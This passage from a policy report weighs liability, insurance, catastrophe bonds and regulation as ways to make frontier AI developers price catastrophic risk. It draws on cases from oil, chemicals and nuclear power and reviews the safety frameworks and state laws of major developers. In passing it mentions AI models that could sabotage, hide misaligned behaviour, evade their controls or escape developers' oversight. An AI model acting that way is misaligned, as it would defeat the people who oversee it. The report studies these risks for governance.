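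Trout again uses the nuclear industry as a model. One insurance pool there covers harm to the public and sends its own engineers to inspect plants. Because the pool has no competitors, it can pay for safety research without helping a rival, and its customers can't switch insurers when they dislike its advice. The industry also has its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which once told a utility's board and the federal regulator about warnings that managers had ignored, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs.

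Weil, by contrast, relies on competition to keep premiums accurate. This probably works for frequent claims, because an insurer that charges too little soon loses money. With catastrophes, an insurer could undercharge for decades and look successful until the disaster came, so competition would tend to favour the most optimistic insurer. Trout's arrangement avoids that problem, but a mutual owned by a handful of AI companies might be too lenient with them. Trout acknowledges that self-regulation in the nuclear industry also depended on a constant threat of government action.

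### Shared liability among developers

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one frontier developer causes a catastrophe it cannot pay for, the others should have to cover the rest. Each would owe a share based on how risky it was, which regulators might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. State guaranty funds work similarly when an insurer fails.

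If there were five developers with $150 billion each, victims could collect up to $750 billion, or 7.5 percent of the loss in the worked example. At a risk of 1 in 100, one developer's wide release would cost the other four a combined $6 billion in expectation, while that developer would gain only $0.9 billion by choosing wide over staged release. The other four would have good reason to pay it not to release widely, or to threaten to stop working with it. If all five decided as one company, they would accept wide release only at risks below 1 in 355.

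To apply this pressure, the companies would need to know how safe their rivals' models were and be free to make agreements about them, so Friedman would write an antitrust exemption into the law. He considers the objection that a developer will be less careful if its rivals pay for its mistakes. His main answer is to charge the rivals only after the responsible developer has run out of money. Other people already bear the cost of its carelessness beyond that point, and the proposal moves some of that cost from victims to companies that might be able to prevent the harm.

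Friedman worries that letting a developer go bankrupt could interrupt important safety work or let a less scrupulous company buy its technology, so he also discusses charging the other companies before the developer goes bankrupt. Another problem is that an AI catastrophe would probably cut the value of all AI companies just when they owed the most. The arrangement could also make careful developers less cautious. If a reckless rival has already put their assets at risk, they have less to lose by making a dangerous release of their own.

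### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already pass some hurricane and earthquake risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose the same for AI. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a high rate of interest. If a defined disaster occurred, the money would go towards the damage and the investors would lose it. Otherwise they would get it back when the bond matured. Compensation would not depend on the investors' ability to pay later, because the money would already be set aside.

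The interest each developer pays would include a surcharge tied to an independent index of its safety. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2 percent of the fund a year. Investors in new kinds of risk want several times that on top of the expected loss itself, so the developer would pay 10 to 14 percent a year. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, they could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

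Even $5 billion would cover only 0.05 percent of the loss in the worked example. The incentive to improve safety is also small. If poor safety raised the interest on a developer's $100 million share of the fund from 10 to 14 percent, the developer would pay an extra $4 million a year, compared with the $12 billion it earns from wide release. The price might be more useful than the payout, because it would give outsiders a risk estimate made by people with money at stake. Reti and Weil note that a failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices would suggest the risk was higher than developers had assumed. But the price couldn't reveal much about the risk of extinction, because investors would lose everything whether or not they owned the bonds.

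The bond must also define what disaster triggers payment. Waiting for a court judgment would be accurate but slow. Using a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow faster payment, but the event might happen without a catastrophe, or the reverse. A third option is to pay when total AI losses across the industry pass a set amount, which avoids arguments over who was responsible but weakens each developer's reason to be careful.

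### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Does the developer pay before the catastrophe? | Does it need a probability estimate? | Does it reach harms that nobody survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages | Yes, but only after a near miss | Yes, from juries | Yes, if near misses are common enough |
| State indemnity fee | Yes | Yes, from surveyed experts | Yes |
| Price-Anderson rules | Premiums before, pooled payments after | Yes, from insurers | No |
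| Mandatory insurance | Yes, through premiums | Yes, from insurers | Only if precautions against smaller losses also help |
| Shared residual liability | No | No, but companies must judge their rivals | No |
| Catastrophe bonds | Yes, through interest | Yes, from investors and a safety index | No |

Only the indemnity fee and punitive damages would charge a developer directly for the risk of extinction. Someone would have to estimate that risk for both, and the fee would also require putting a price on extinction. At the American value of a statistical life, the fee for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be $113.6 billion, enough to stop any release in the example.

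### The case for direct regulation

The government could instead forbid a release until the developer has met set conditions. Shavell compares liability with safety regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether victims are likely to sue, and what each system costs to run. For everyday harms from AI, liability does well on most of these. Developers know more about the risk than officials do, they can pay, and liability costs less to run because courts act only when someone has been hurt. In a catastrophe, the developer can't pay in full, and the victims may not survive to sue.

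If a rule applies before release, the penalty for breaking it can be losing the release. In the worked example the release is worth $12 billion, which the developer can certainly lose. A regulator could refuse permission until the developer had spent $1 billion on safety, the amount that is best for society, instead of the $122 million it would choose, and would not have to collect damages.

Regulators must know what to require, however. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disputes the view of Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. He told Filan that a jury needs to know how large the risk was, but someone writing detailed safety rules also needs to know how to reduce it. He argued that even the leading laboratories don't know how to build safe systems, and that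 Congress is unlikely to know better. Liability leaves the developer to work out how to make its system safe, or to wait until someone does.

This argument is strong against rules about how to train a model, but weaker against rules about how to release one, because staging a release requires no new science. Suppose a regulator believes that some models have a 1 in 100 risk and the rest are safe, but can't tell which are which. In the worked example, requiring staged release for all of them would give up $10 billion of benefits for each safe model and save almost $90 billion in expectation for each dangerous one, so the regulator should require it if more than about one in ten models is dangerous.

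Weil himself would accept mandatory approval before release, as with new drugs, as a backstop if warning shots turn out to be rare. His disagreement with supporters of regulation is therefore smallest for harms that nobody would survive, where the case for direct regulation is strongest. He also wants any safety law to state that it doesn't replace lawsuits.

### What had become law by December 2026

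As of early December 2026, no country appears to have adopted punitive damages for uninsurable AI risk, Trout's indemnity, shared liability among AI developers, compulsory insurance for AI catastrophes, or Reti and Weil's bonds. Similar measures exist for other dangers. The Price-Anderson Act, which covers liability for nuclear accidents, runs until the end of 2065. Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and Allen notes that every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. The US federal government shares the largest insured losses from terrorism, up to a total of $100 billion a year.

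American states have gone further with direct regulation. In July, Illinois passed a law on frontier AI modelled on those of California and New York (Dougherty, 2026, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*). The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit may uncover a danger, but it doesn't charge the developer for harm the developer couldn't afford to compensate. Connecticut created a pilot programme to approve up to five private auditors, whose certificates would help a company defend itself in court and so could lower its expected damages. A California bill to give certified companies more protection from lawsuits failed.

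The Trump administration was relying on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued, as Sacks did, that liability would work better than new rules, but Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found that few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent does harm. Several bills would change the law. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors, and Weil thinks a simple amendment could turn this into an insurance requirement. A draft Senate bill would impose a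 duty of care, let the government stop a release, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The European Union dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025, though EU strict liability rules for software were about to take effect. China has announced measures to make AI insurance cheaper and easier for businesses to buy. Allen says these measures are meant to speed up the use of AI, which is different from making developers pay for the risks they create.

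## How firms in other industries have handled catastrophic risk

Nobody has tried most of these remedies on AI developers, but governments have often changed how much other firms must pay for the harm they do, and economists have measured how those firms responded. The best evidence comes from oil wells, fuel tanks and chemical plants, where the firms are often small. Evidence about much larger companies comes from court records and the aftermath of two disasters.

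### Oil wells in Texas

An oil or gas well that has stopped producing can leak methane and contaminate groundwater until someone plugs it. If the owner goes bankrupt first, the well becomes an "orphan" and the state has to plug it. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied what happened when Texas made it harder for firms to escape these costs through bankruptcy. He roughly estimates that a single orphan well does about $120,000 of damage, mostly by putting groundwater at risk. Around 2000, two-fifths of the state's operators had annual revenue below $87,000, which is less than the damage from one such well.

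A law passed in June 2001 required every operator to post a bond that would pay for some of the clean-up if the operator didn't. Insurers based their prices on a firm's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). The rule took effect for each operator when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator had assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare firms that already needed a bond with similar firms that didn't need one yet.

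The share of the smallest fifth of operators leaving the industry rose from 16.5 percent in the year before the bond requirement took effect to 28.3 percent the next year. Among the largest fifth, it rose only from 7.0 to 7.1 percent. Small firms produced about 5 percent less oil and gas once they needed a bond. Firms leaving the industry went from abandoning about eight wells for every 100 leases they operated to abandoning two or three. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23 percent.

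The number of blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig. This is the least certain of the results. Half of the blowout records had no permit number to link them reliably to a firm, so Boomhower used statewide totals, which other changes in the industry could have affected. The fall was 51 percent when Boomhower used Louisiana, which had no such law, as a comparison.

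These results fit Shavell's theory well. The firms least able to pay for damage changed the most, and larger firms with better records took over most of the production that small firms gave up. But the bonds were too small to pay for the damage. In 2015, money from bankrupt firms' bonds covered less than 16 percent of what Texas spent on plugging wells, according to *A Cleaner Path for Oil in Texas* (2020), a report by the campaign group Environment Texas. Bonds on federal land averaged $3,873 per well in 2023, about 5 percent of the estimated clean-up cost, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers*.

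A bond can therefore make firms more careful even if it covers only a small part of the harm, as long as it costs enough to matter to them. The bond cost enough to matter to a driller with $87,000 in revenue. But an AI developer that expects to earn $12 billion from a release would hardly notice a bond that covered a similarly small share of the possible harm if the premium reflected only the expected loss.

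### Leaking fuel tanks

Federal rules issued in 1988 require owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they can pay for leaks. They can buy private insurance that covers at least $1 million per leak or join a state fund with similar cover, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?* Michigan switched to private insurance, while Illinois and Indiana kept their state programmes.

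Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, used 14 years of data on individual fuel stations and other sites to compare state funds with private insurance. Switching from a state fund to private insurance reduced leaks by more than 20 percent. In one state, the switch prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and avoided more than $400 million in clean-up costs and environmental harm, or roughly $130,000 per leak. The insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace tanks that were likely to leak.

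The tank owners had cover under both systems, so the study measures the effect of charging riskier owners more, not the effect of insurance itself. Its result also depends heavily on the few states that changed systems, which may have differed from the others in ways the data didn't capture.

*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) explains why insurance can work better than fines or safety rules for small firms with underground storage tanks. Fines after a leak don't deter a firm that can escape them by declaring bankruptcy, and small firms also ignore rules about how to manage their tanks. Insurance makes the owner pay before a leak happens. But a $1 million policy could usually cover these leaks, which are far smaller than the catastrophe in the worked example.

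### Keeping the hazard in another company

Firms can also reduce what they might have to pay by changing who owns the hazard. In the United States, the Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million each. A subsidiary that can't afford this may go bankrupt, and courts may then have to decide whether its parent company must pay. Until 1998, some federal appeal courts held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. The Supreme Court then ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had directly run the polluting site.

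In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) studied plants owned by 6,953 parent companies. They compared plants in regions where this ruling gave parents more protection with plants in regions where the courts had already followed a narrow rule. Over the next five years, plants of the newly protected parents increased their toxic ground pollution by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes. Akey and Appel found no clear change in output or employment, so the extra pollution came from weaker precautions, not higher production.

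The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances, where the parent's protection was most likely to matter. It was also stronger when the parent was close to financial distress or paid its executives in ways that rewarded risk. The study measures routine pollution, so a 5 percent rise in emissions is weak evidence of how much the chance of a rare accident would change. A company that spends less on filters may not be equally willing to risk a disaster.

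A company can leave dangerous work to a small independent firm instead of a subsidiary. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied industries whose workers were exposed to substances that caused disease many years later. A firm that handles such a substance may have closed or spent its money by the time anyone sues. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that attempts to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the US economy by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980.

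They had to infer the motive from where small firms appeared, and large companies have other reasons to buy services from small ones. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a later study of state laws that made polluters strictly liable, casts some doubt on the size of the effect. It found that the laws reduced toxic releases and that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but that the number of small firms hadn't necessarily grown.

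More recent evidence comes from the oil industry. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. Owners were more likely to sell wells that earned little, often to smaller companies. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), sold wells that no longer produced were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged five years after the sale than similar wells that hadn't been sold. Some of these sales may have been efficient, because a small company with low costs can keep an old well going for longer. But a small company is also more likely to go bankrupt before paying to plug the well.

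### DuPont's decision in 1984

Insolvency can't explain every failure of deterrence. The chemical company DuPont was rich enough to pay for the harm it did, but it still polluted the drinking water around its West Virginia plant for decades. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses internal documents that came out in lawsuits to reconstruct the choice DuPont's executives faced.

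DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon. By 1984 its staff knew that PFOA was toxic, didn't break down in the environment and built up in human blood. They then found it in tap water near the plant. In May that year, the heads of the company's business units met to discuss whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but burn the waste, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping. DuPont carried on as before and later more than doubled production.

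Shapira and Zingales estimated what each option was worth in 1984. Continuing to use PFOA would bring in about $1.1 billion in profits. An incinerator would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million after discounting later payments. Without it, the damage to the health of 70,000 people living nearby would cost at least $369 million. Burning the waste was clearly best for society, since it would have cost about a twentieth as much as the harm.

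For DuPont's shareholders, the incinerator was worth buying only if

π × L > $18.8 million,

where π is the chance that DuPont would be caught and L is the penalty it would then pay. DuPont eventually paid over $1.1 billion, but most of this came in 2017, 33 years after the meeting. Shapira and Zingales discounted the payments at 9.8 percent a year, the interest rate on US Treasury bills in 1984. At that rate, the $670 million settlement of 2017 was worth only about $31 million in 1984, and all the penalties together were worth about $100 million. Polluting was therefore the more profitable choice if the chance of getting caught was below about 19 percent. If DuPont had had to pay the same penalties immediately, adjusted for inflation, that figure would have been between 3 and 4 percent.

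Shapira and Zingales can't confirm how likely DuPont's executives thought they were to be caught, but they argue that the executives probably put the chance below 19 percent, because DuPont was caught only after several unlikely events. For example, the farmers who first sued found a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies, and West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a toxic substance to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Four independent events with a 50 percent chance each would all happen only about 6 percent of the time.

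This argument probably understates the chance of detection. An unlikely combination of events exposed DuPont, but a whistleblower, another lawsuit or a curious scientist might also have done so. The chance of getting caught is the chance that any of these things happens. Better evidence for a low estimate comes from 1991, when the EPA offered reduced penalties to companies that reported chemical risks late. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

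The executives may also have underestimated the harm. A memo on the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that PFOA "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure", but left out important evidence. When DuPont's scientists asked for money in 1991 to study the effects of exposure, the executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

### How managers treat small probabilities

The calculation for DuPont assumes that executives multiply a penalty by its probability. March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, found that managers rarely think this way. (Zur Shapira is not the Shapira who studied DuPont.) Their evidence came from earlier research, including interviews with 50 American and Israeli executives. Managers paid little attention to probability estimates, and their decisions depended heavily on whether they were focusing on a performance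 target. Managers distinguished sharply between taking risks, which they saw as part of the job, and gambling.

March and Shapira argued that managers tend to ignore very unlikely outcomes, however serious. An organisation that ignores many such dangers will keep being surprised by disasters, even though each one was unlikely. The managers' habit resembles Bernoulli's advice to treat tiny probabilities as zero, except that they had no fixed cut-off and hadn't thought about the combined risk.

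Managers may not act the way they say they do in interviews, and most of their decisions involved ordinary business losses. But if March and Shapira are right, the timing of a charge affects behaviour more than expected value suggests. In the worked example, a manager might ignore a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the whole company, but a $985 million fee due before release would appear in the budget, and the manager would have to meet a target after paying it.

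### BP and the Gulf oil spill

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. BP operated the well, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 capped its liability for damages at $75 million, on top of the cost of removing the oil. BP's costs eventually came to about $65 billion.

The cap failed to protect BP for several reasons. It didn't cover clean-up costs or penalties for breaking other laws, and it didn't apply if gross negligence or a breach of federal safety rules had caused the spill. BP also had a large American business to protect. It said it wouldn't rely on the cap, and under pressure from the White House it agreed to put $20 billion into a compensation fund. A developer that treated a legal cap on damages as the most it could lose might therefore set its private price too low.

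But the prospect of such losses didn't prevent the spill. The presidential commission that investigated it found that many of the decisions that made a blowout more likely had saved the companies time and money. The managers may have thought a blowout was too unlikely to matter, or may not have realised how much one would cost. We can't tell from a single accident which explanation is right, or how many other accidents the fear of liability has prevented.

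BP could pay for the Deepwater Horizon spill because it had been worth roughly $180 billion beforehand. The case shows that the law and political pressure can make a rich company pay for a harm smaller than its assets.

### TEPCO and Fukushima

Japanese law is stricter on paper, because it makes the company that runs a nuclear plant strictly liable for damage from an accident, without any cap. In March 2011, a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO)'s Fukushima Daiichi plant. TEPCO was required to have financial security of 120 billion yen for the plant. By 2023 the government's estimate of the total cost, including compensation and decommissioning, had risen to more than 23 trillion yen.

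TEPCO couldn't have paid this on its own. In 2011 the state set up a body to fund compensation, and in 2012 it spent 1 trillion yen on shares that gave it control of the company. TEPCO stayed in business and its bondholders got their money. It and other nuclear companies were to repay the compensation funds over many years. The rescue helped the victims, who might have received much less from a bankrupt company.

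A rescue can weaken deterrence if people expect it, and Japan's liability law already provided for government help when damage exceeded a company's financial security. Lenders therefore had less reason to demand higher interest from a company that took too few precautions. Shareholders still had a great deal to lose despite the government's support, as TEPCO's share price fell by more than 90 percent within three months of the accident.

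In 2008, a calculation for TEPCO suggested that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where the main reactor buildings stood on ground about 10 metres above the sea. The company's managers doubted the assumptions and asked outside engineers to review them. In 2011, a tsunami flooded the plant before TEPCO had built a sea wall or otherwise acted on the estimate. A Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen in 2022, but an appeal court overturned the decision in 2025 because it thought they couldn't have foreseen the danger clearly enough. Even if the order had stood, the executives could not have paid more than their personal wealth, which was far less than 13 trillion yen.

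### What carries over to AI developers

A firm's wealth matters only relative to the harm it could do, so the studies of small firms can apply to AI developers even though these are among the richest companies in the world. The largest Texas drillers barely responded to the bond rule, presumably because they could already pay for the damage. A small driller's annual revenue of $87,000 would cover about 70 percent of the damage from one orphan well. The developer in the worked example could pay for 1.5 percent of the harm from wide release, so by this measure it resembles the small drillers much more than the large ones.

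In the example, staged release could cause a loss of at most $40 billion, which is less than BP paid for the oil spill. BP's experience suggests that courts and political pressure could make a rich developer pay for a loss of that size. But the $10 trillion loss from wide release is about 150 times what BP paid.

Developers could also copy companies that moved hazards elsewhere. Suppose the developer puts its model in a subsidiary with only $5 billion, and the courts won't make the parent pay more. The developer can then lose at most $5 billion under either wide or staged release. Wide release earns it $2 billion more, so it would choose wide release however likely a catastrophe was. A rule that made developers buy insurance or pay a fee would have to cover subsidiaries and anyone who bought or licensed the model, or the riskiest models might end up with the companies least able to pay.

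The 20 percent fall in fuel leaks and the 69 percent fall in blowouts don't show how much an insurance requirement would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Fuel tanks leak often enough for insurers to learn within a few years which ones to charge more for, but insurers have no such record for AI catastrophes. Regulators can also count orphan wells and weigh toxic waste, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much catastrophic risk a model creates.

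The earlier harms were also local. When Texas operators went bankrupt, the state could plug at least some of the wells, and Japan's government could support TEPCO because most of the country's economy was still working. A catastrophe that damaged many countries at once might leave no government able to do the same. In Texas, careless firms could leave the industry while safer ones took over their production. There are only a few leading AI developers, so an insurer or regulator has far fewer records to compare. If one developer were removed, its customers might move to another that is no safer.

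DuPont's lesson about information applies better to AI. DuPont's staff found PFOA in the tap water long before the neighbours knew, and a developer may be the first to discover that its model can help with an attack or evade its controls. Penalties that arrive years later, if at all, give a company little reason to look for such evidence or to publish it. An AI catastrophe would probably come to light much faster than PFOA did, but too late for a warning to help. Outsiders therefore need access to the test results before the release.

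## How AI developers decide in practice

The leading AI developers publish some of their test results, along with policies describing which results would make them restrict a model. Most of these policies use capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which the company adds safeguards or limits access. No developer appears to publish a price for catastrophic risk or the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept.

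### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic lists four thresholds in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred experts able to design a new weapon that might do as much harm as Covid-19. It crosses the third if it has enough access and cunning to carry out sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe much more likely.

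The fourth threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, so if the computing power and efficiency behind new models had together been growing ninefold a year, they would have to grow 81-fold in a year.

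Crossing a threshold doesn't automatically stop a release. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can demand an outside review, but neither body has to approve a decision unless an argument about competitors' models plays a major role in it. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

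This procedure most resembles expected value, because it weighs both harms and benefits, but it doesn't require Anthropic to quantify either. The promise Anthropic dropped in February, to keep risks "below acceptable levels", set a limit on risk but didn't quantify it.

In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the fourth threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to a prospectus amendment quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the company's research as a whole.

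Meeting the threshold may not oblige Anthropic to slow down. It has promised to delay a model this capable if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. But Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic would also have to delay if its own protections were weaker and all its competitors could show that they had contained the risk, but nobody has shown that yet.

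### OpenAI's policies

OpenAI has two overlapping policies. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 covers "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets Californian and European law (OpenAI, 2026). This second policy covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident.

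In the newer document, OpenAI sorts abilities into three tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but it has not yet set any for harmful manipulation. For example, a model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice enough help to make a known threat. OpenAI then considers the risk that remains after its safeguards, and will not deploy the model without further protection if this risk exceeds an acceptable level. This is a risk limit, though OpenAI doesn't publish the level. Unlike in Anthropic's current procedure, benefits play no role in deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

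OpenAI also adds a safety margin. It has treated some models as having crossed a threshold, without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule this out. A company that does this assumes the model has the most dangerous abilities it considers plausible, much as a developer using maxmin expected utility acts on the highest probability of catastrophe in its range.

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the company's leaders made the decisions, and the board could reverse them. It is unclear how much expertise the process drew on by the summer of 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI said the team still existed.

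Both companies measure some dangers against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI compares the help its model gives a novice to the help available from tools in 2021, and Anthropic compares its model's help with new weapons to that of the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release therefore doesn't make a model look less dangerous on these tests. If each company compared its model to the latest one on the market, small increases in danger could add up to a large one without any company crossing a threshold. Anthropic can still take competitors into account when it decides what to do about a model that has crossed a threshold.

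### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published similar policies in 2025. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 set "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons. Once a model reached one of these levels, a governance body had to find its safety case adequate before a general release. Like the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle, this rule put the burden of proof on those who wanted to release the model, although the governance body was part of the company.

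Meta's most serious threshold depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any such model. It also promised not to release a model that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe without being the only means of doing so. A leadership team made the decision. The word "uniquely" builds marginal risk into the most serious threshold, because a model can't be the only means of causing a disaster if a competitor's model would work just as well.

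xAI was unusual in publishing numerical limits. In August 2025 it said it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information, such as help with biological weapons. Companies can test this limit easily, but it measures how a model responds to a set of questions and not how likely a catastrophe is. A determined attacker can ask 20 times.

| Developer | What triggers a restriction | Closest decision rule |
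|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Dangerous abilities whose risks outweigh the benefits | Expected value, without numbers |
| OpenAI (May 2026) | Residual risk above an acceptable level | Risk limit, without a number |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | A critical capability without an adequate safety case | Precaution, with the burden of proof on release |
| Meta (February 2025) | Significant or unique help with a catastrophe | Risk limit on marginal risk |
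| xAI (August 2025) | Answering 1 in 20 or more restricted requests | Numerical limit on behaviour |

### Risks described in words

Anthropic makes the most detailed public argument about its own risks, but it states its main conclusions in words rather than numbers. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company argues that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", that severe, undetected misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe even if such misalignment exists.

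Different readers could get very different numbers from these words. American intelligence analysts use "unlikely" for a probability of 20 to 45 percent and "very unlikely" for 5 to 20 percent. Suppose one reader takes the lowest figure in each range and gives the safeguards a 60 percent chance of working. If the three claims are independent, the risk is

0.20 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.4 percent,

or 1 in 250. Another reader might take "unlikely" to mean 5 percent and "very unlikely" to mean 1 percent, which makes the risk 1 in 5,000. In the worked example, staged release is best for society at the first figure and wide release at the second.

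Anthropic considers this kind of catastrophe more likely to come from models it uses internally than from those it sells, so restricting a release would remove only part of the risk. It also relies partly on subjective judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its record of changes to the policy that confidently ruling out the research threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult".

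A precise figure for the risk would suggest knowledge that nobody has, so companies have good reason to describe it in words. But a range of figures would be just as honest, and would let readers check whether a company's decision was consistent with its beliefs. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, so it may already have figures that it leaves out of its public framework.

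### What the law requires

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape their developers' control. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law.

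These laws set a threshold for the size of the harm but no maximum probability. The threshold is also far below the harm in the worked example. At $14.2 million per life, 50 deaths are equivalent to $710 million. The developer in the example could pay $1 billion with less than 1 percent of its assets, so ordinary liability should give it a strong reason to avoid a disaster of that size. A company that treated every risk above the legal threshold alike would have no reason to take more care to avoid a $10 trillion loss than a $1 billion one.

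Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. They must allow a safety margin, and may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Each company decides what counts as acceptable, so OpenAI, which follows the code, has a procedure for accepting risk but has not published a figure for how much it will accept.

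SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the worked example, choosing wide over staged release earns the developer an extra $2 billion, 2,000 times the maximum fine for one violation. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the documents they write for these laws separate from their broader safety policies, so breaking a promise that appears only in a broader policy might not violate SB 53.

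### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, so that selected organisations could fix weaknesses in their software first. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

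About two months later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. According to the announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the public model's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. This followed the plan Anthropic had described in April.

The decision fits the argument for waiting, since a short delay kept both options open while defenders worked and Anthropic improved its safeguards. But two months may not have been long enough for the defenders. In Commey's model, with the same waiting times as before, a two-month head start gives them only about a 26 percent chance of deploying their protections in time, half their chance with six months. That estimate is too pessimistic here because Fable 5's safeguards denied attackers some of what the defenders had received.

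Anthropic gave up two months of general sales but hasn't published an estimate of what they would have been worth. The limited release doesn't show whether it compared the lost sales with an expected loss. A company might also have started with a limited release because it was short of computing power or wanted large customers to try the product first.

### OpenAI's slowdown and GPT-6.1 Astra

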